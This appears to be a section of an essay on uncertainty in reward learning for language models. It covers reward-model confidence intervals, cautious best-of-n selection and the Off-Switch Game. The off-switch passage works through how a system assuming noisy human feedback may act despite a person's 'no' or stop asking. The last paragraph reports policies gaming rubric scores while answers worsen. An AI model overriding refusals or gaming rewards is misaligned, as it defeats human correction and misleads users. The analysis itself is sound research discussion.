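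On another benchmark, PPE-P, one of the anchored versions scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% of the Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref. In reinforcement learning, the model without anchors degraded quickly, but the anchored versions stayed stable. Best-of-n gave better results when it ranked answers by a low quantile of the predicted utility instead of the mean.

These results are encouraging, but the anchor labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, and the models without anchors did not have this extra information. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying a strong judge rather than from identifying the spread.

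In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (December 2025), Liu, Lu and Sun assume that everyone shares one reward function but that some people follow it more consistently than others. Their likelihood is logistic, with the difference in reward multiplied by a factor that depends on the annotator's background, such as age, education and familiarity with language models. They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 annotators, using fixed embeddings from a language model.

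They then calculated confidence intervals for the rewards. In one example, two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183, so the data could not show which was better. The intervals assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the fixed features, so they don't allow for anything that the features miss.

Their cautious version of best-of-n chooses the answer with the highest lower confidence limit instead of the highest estimate. They compared cautious and plain versions of four selection rules, using five different numbers of candidate answers for each rule. The cautious version got the higher gold reward in 17 of the 20 cases. The table shows the results for the simplest rule.

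| Answers to choose from | Plain | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

With this rule, caution added 2 to 6 points, but both versions lost about 50 points as the number of answers rose from 40 to 128. If over-optimisation rather than noise caused that drop, allowing for this kind of uncertainty prevented very little of it.

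### Asking before acting

Uncertainty about the reward can be a reason to let people decide, as well as a reason to distrust high scores. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues argued that a machine uncertain about human utility has an incentive to let a person stop it, because it can learn about her utility from her decision.

Suppose a system is considering an action whose utility, compared with doing nothing, has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the system first asks a person who never makes mistakes, it acts only when the utility is positive, which is worth 0.70 on average. An ordinary reward model gives only a single best estimate, here 0.5, with no uncertainty, so a system using it would expect no benefit from asking and has no reason to ask.

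The argument is weaker if people make mistakes. With probit noise of s = 1, asking and always obeying is worth 0.58, but with s = 3 it is worth only 0.41, which is less than acting at once. A system that treats the reply as evidence would estimate the action's utility at −0.23 after a "no" with s = 1, and would not act. With s = 3, it would estimate +0.22 after a "no" and act anyway. Whether the system respects a refusal thus depends on how erratic it assumes the person is. If its likelihood is wrong, it may also become confident in the wrong utility function and stop asking.

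Defenders can reply that designers could require the system to get permission for important actions, whatever the model estimates. That is sensible, but the safety then comes from the rule, not from the uncertainty.

### Are preferences a good stand-in for values?

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences fail to capture the content of human values, that some values may be impossible to rank on a common scale, and that utility theory does not tell us which preferences are acceptable. In their view, AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and the people affected should negotiate those standards.

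Suppose two people both prefer a reply that doesn't criticise a student's essay, one because the student hasn't asked for criticism and the other because she thinks criticism is always unkind. If the student does ask, only the second person's reason still applies.

Someone who favours learning from comparisons could reply that more comparisons would separate these two people, because they would disagree about the second student. We can also model values that don't reduce to one scale, for example with several utility functions, as Benavoli and Azzimonti do for conflicting aims. And we could ask which reply better meets the standards of a good tutor, rather than which one a person likes. The same likelihood would then let us learn an f that measures how well a reply meets those standards.

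These replies show that the mathematics can accommodate much of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want. They are weaker on the question of which preferences are acceptable, because comparisons can teach a model to apply a standard but cannot justify it. The Stanford textbook makes a similar concession when it concludes that learning from preferences turns the alignment problem into questions about whose preferences to learn, how to combine them, and when to defer to or override them.

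Replacing preferences with agreed standards would not remove the need for error bars either. The checklists in *Rubric Dropout* were written standards, and the policies trained on them still learned to score higher while their answers got worse.
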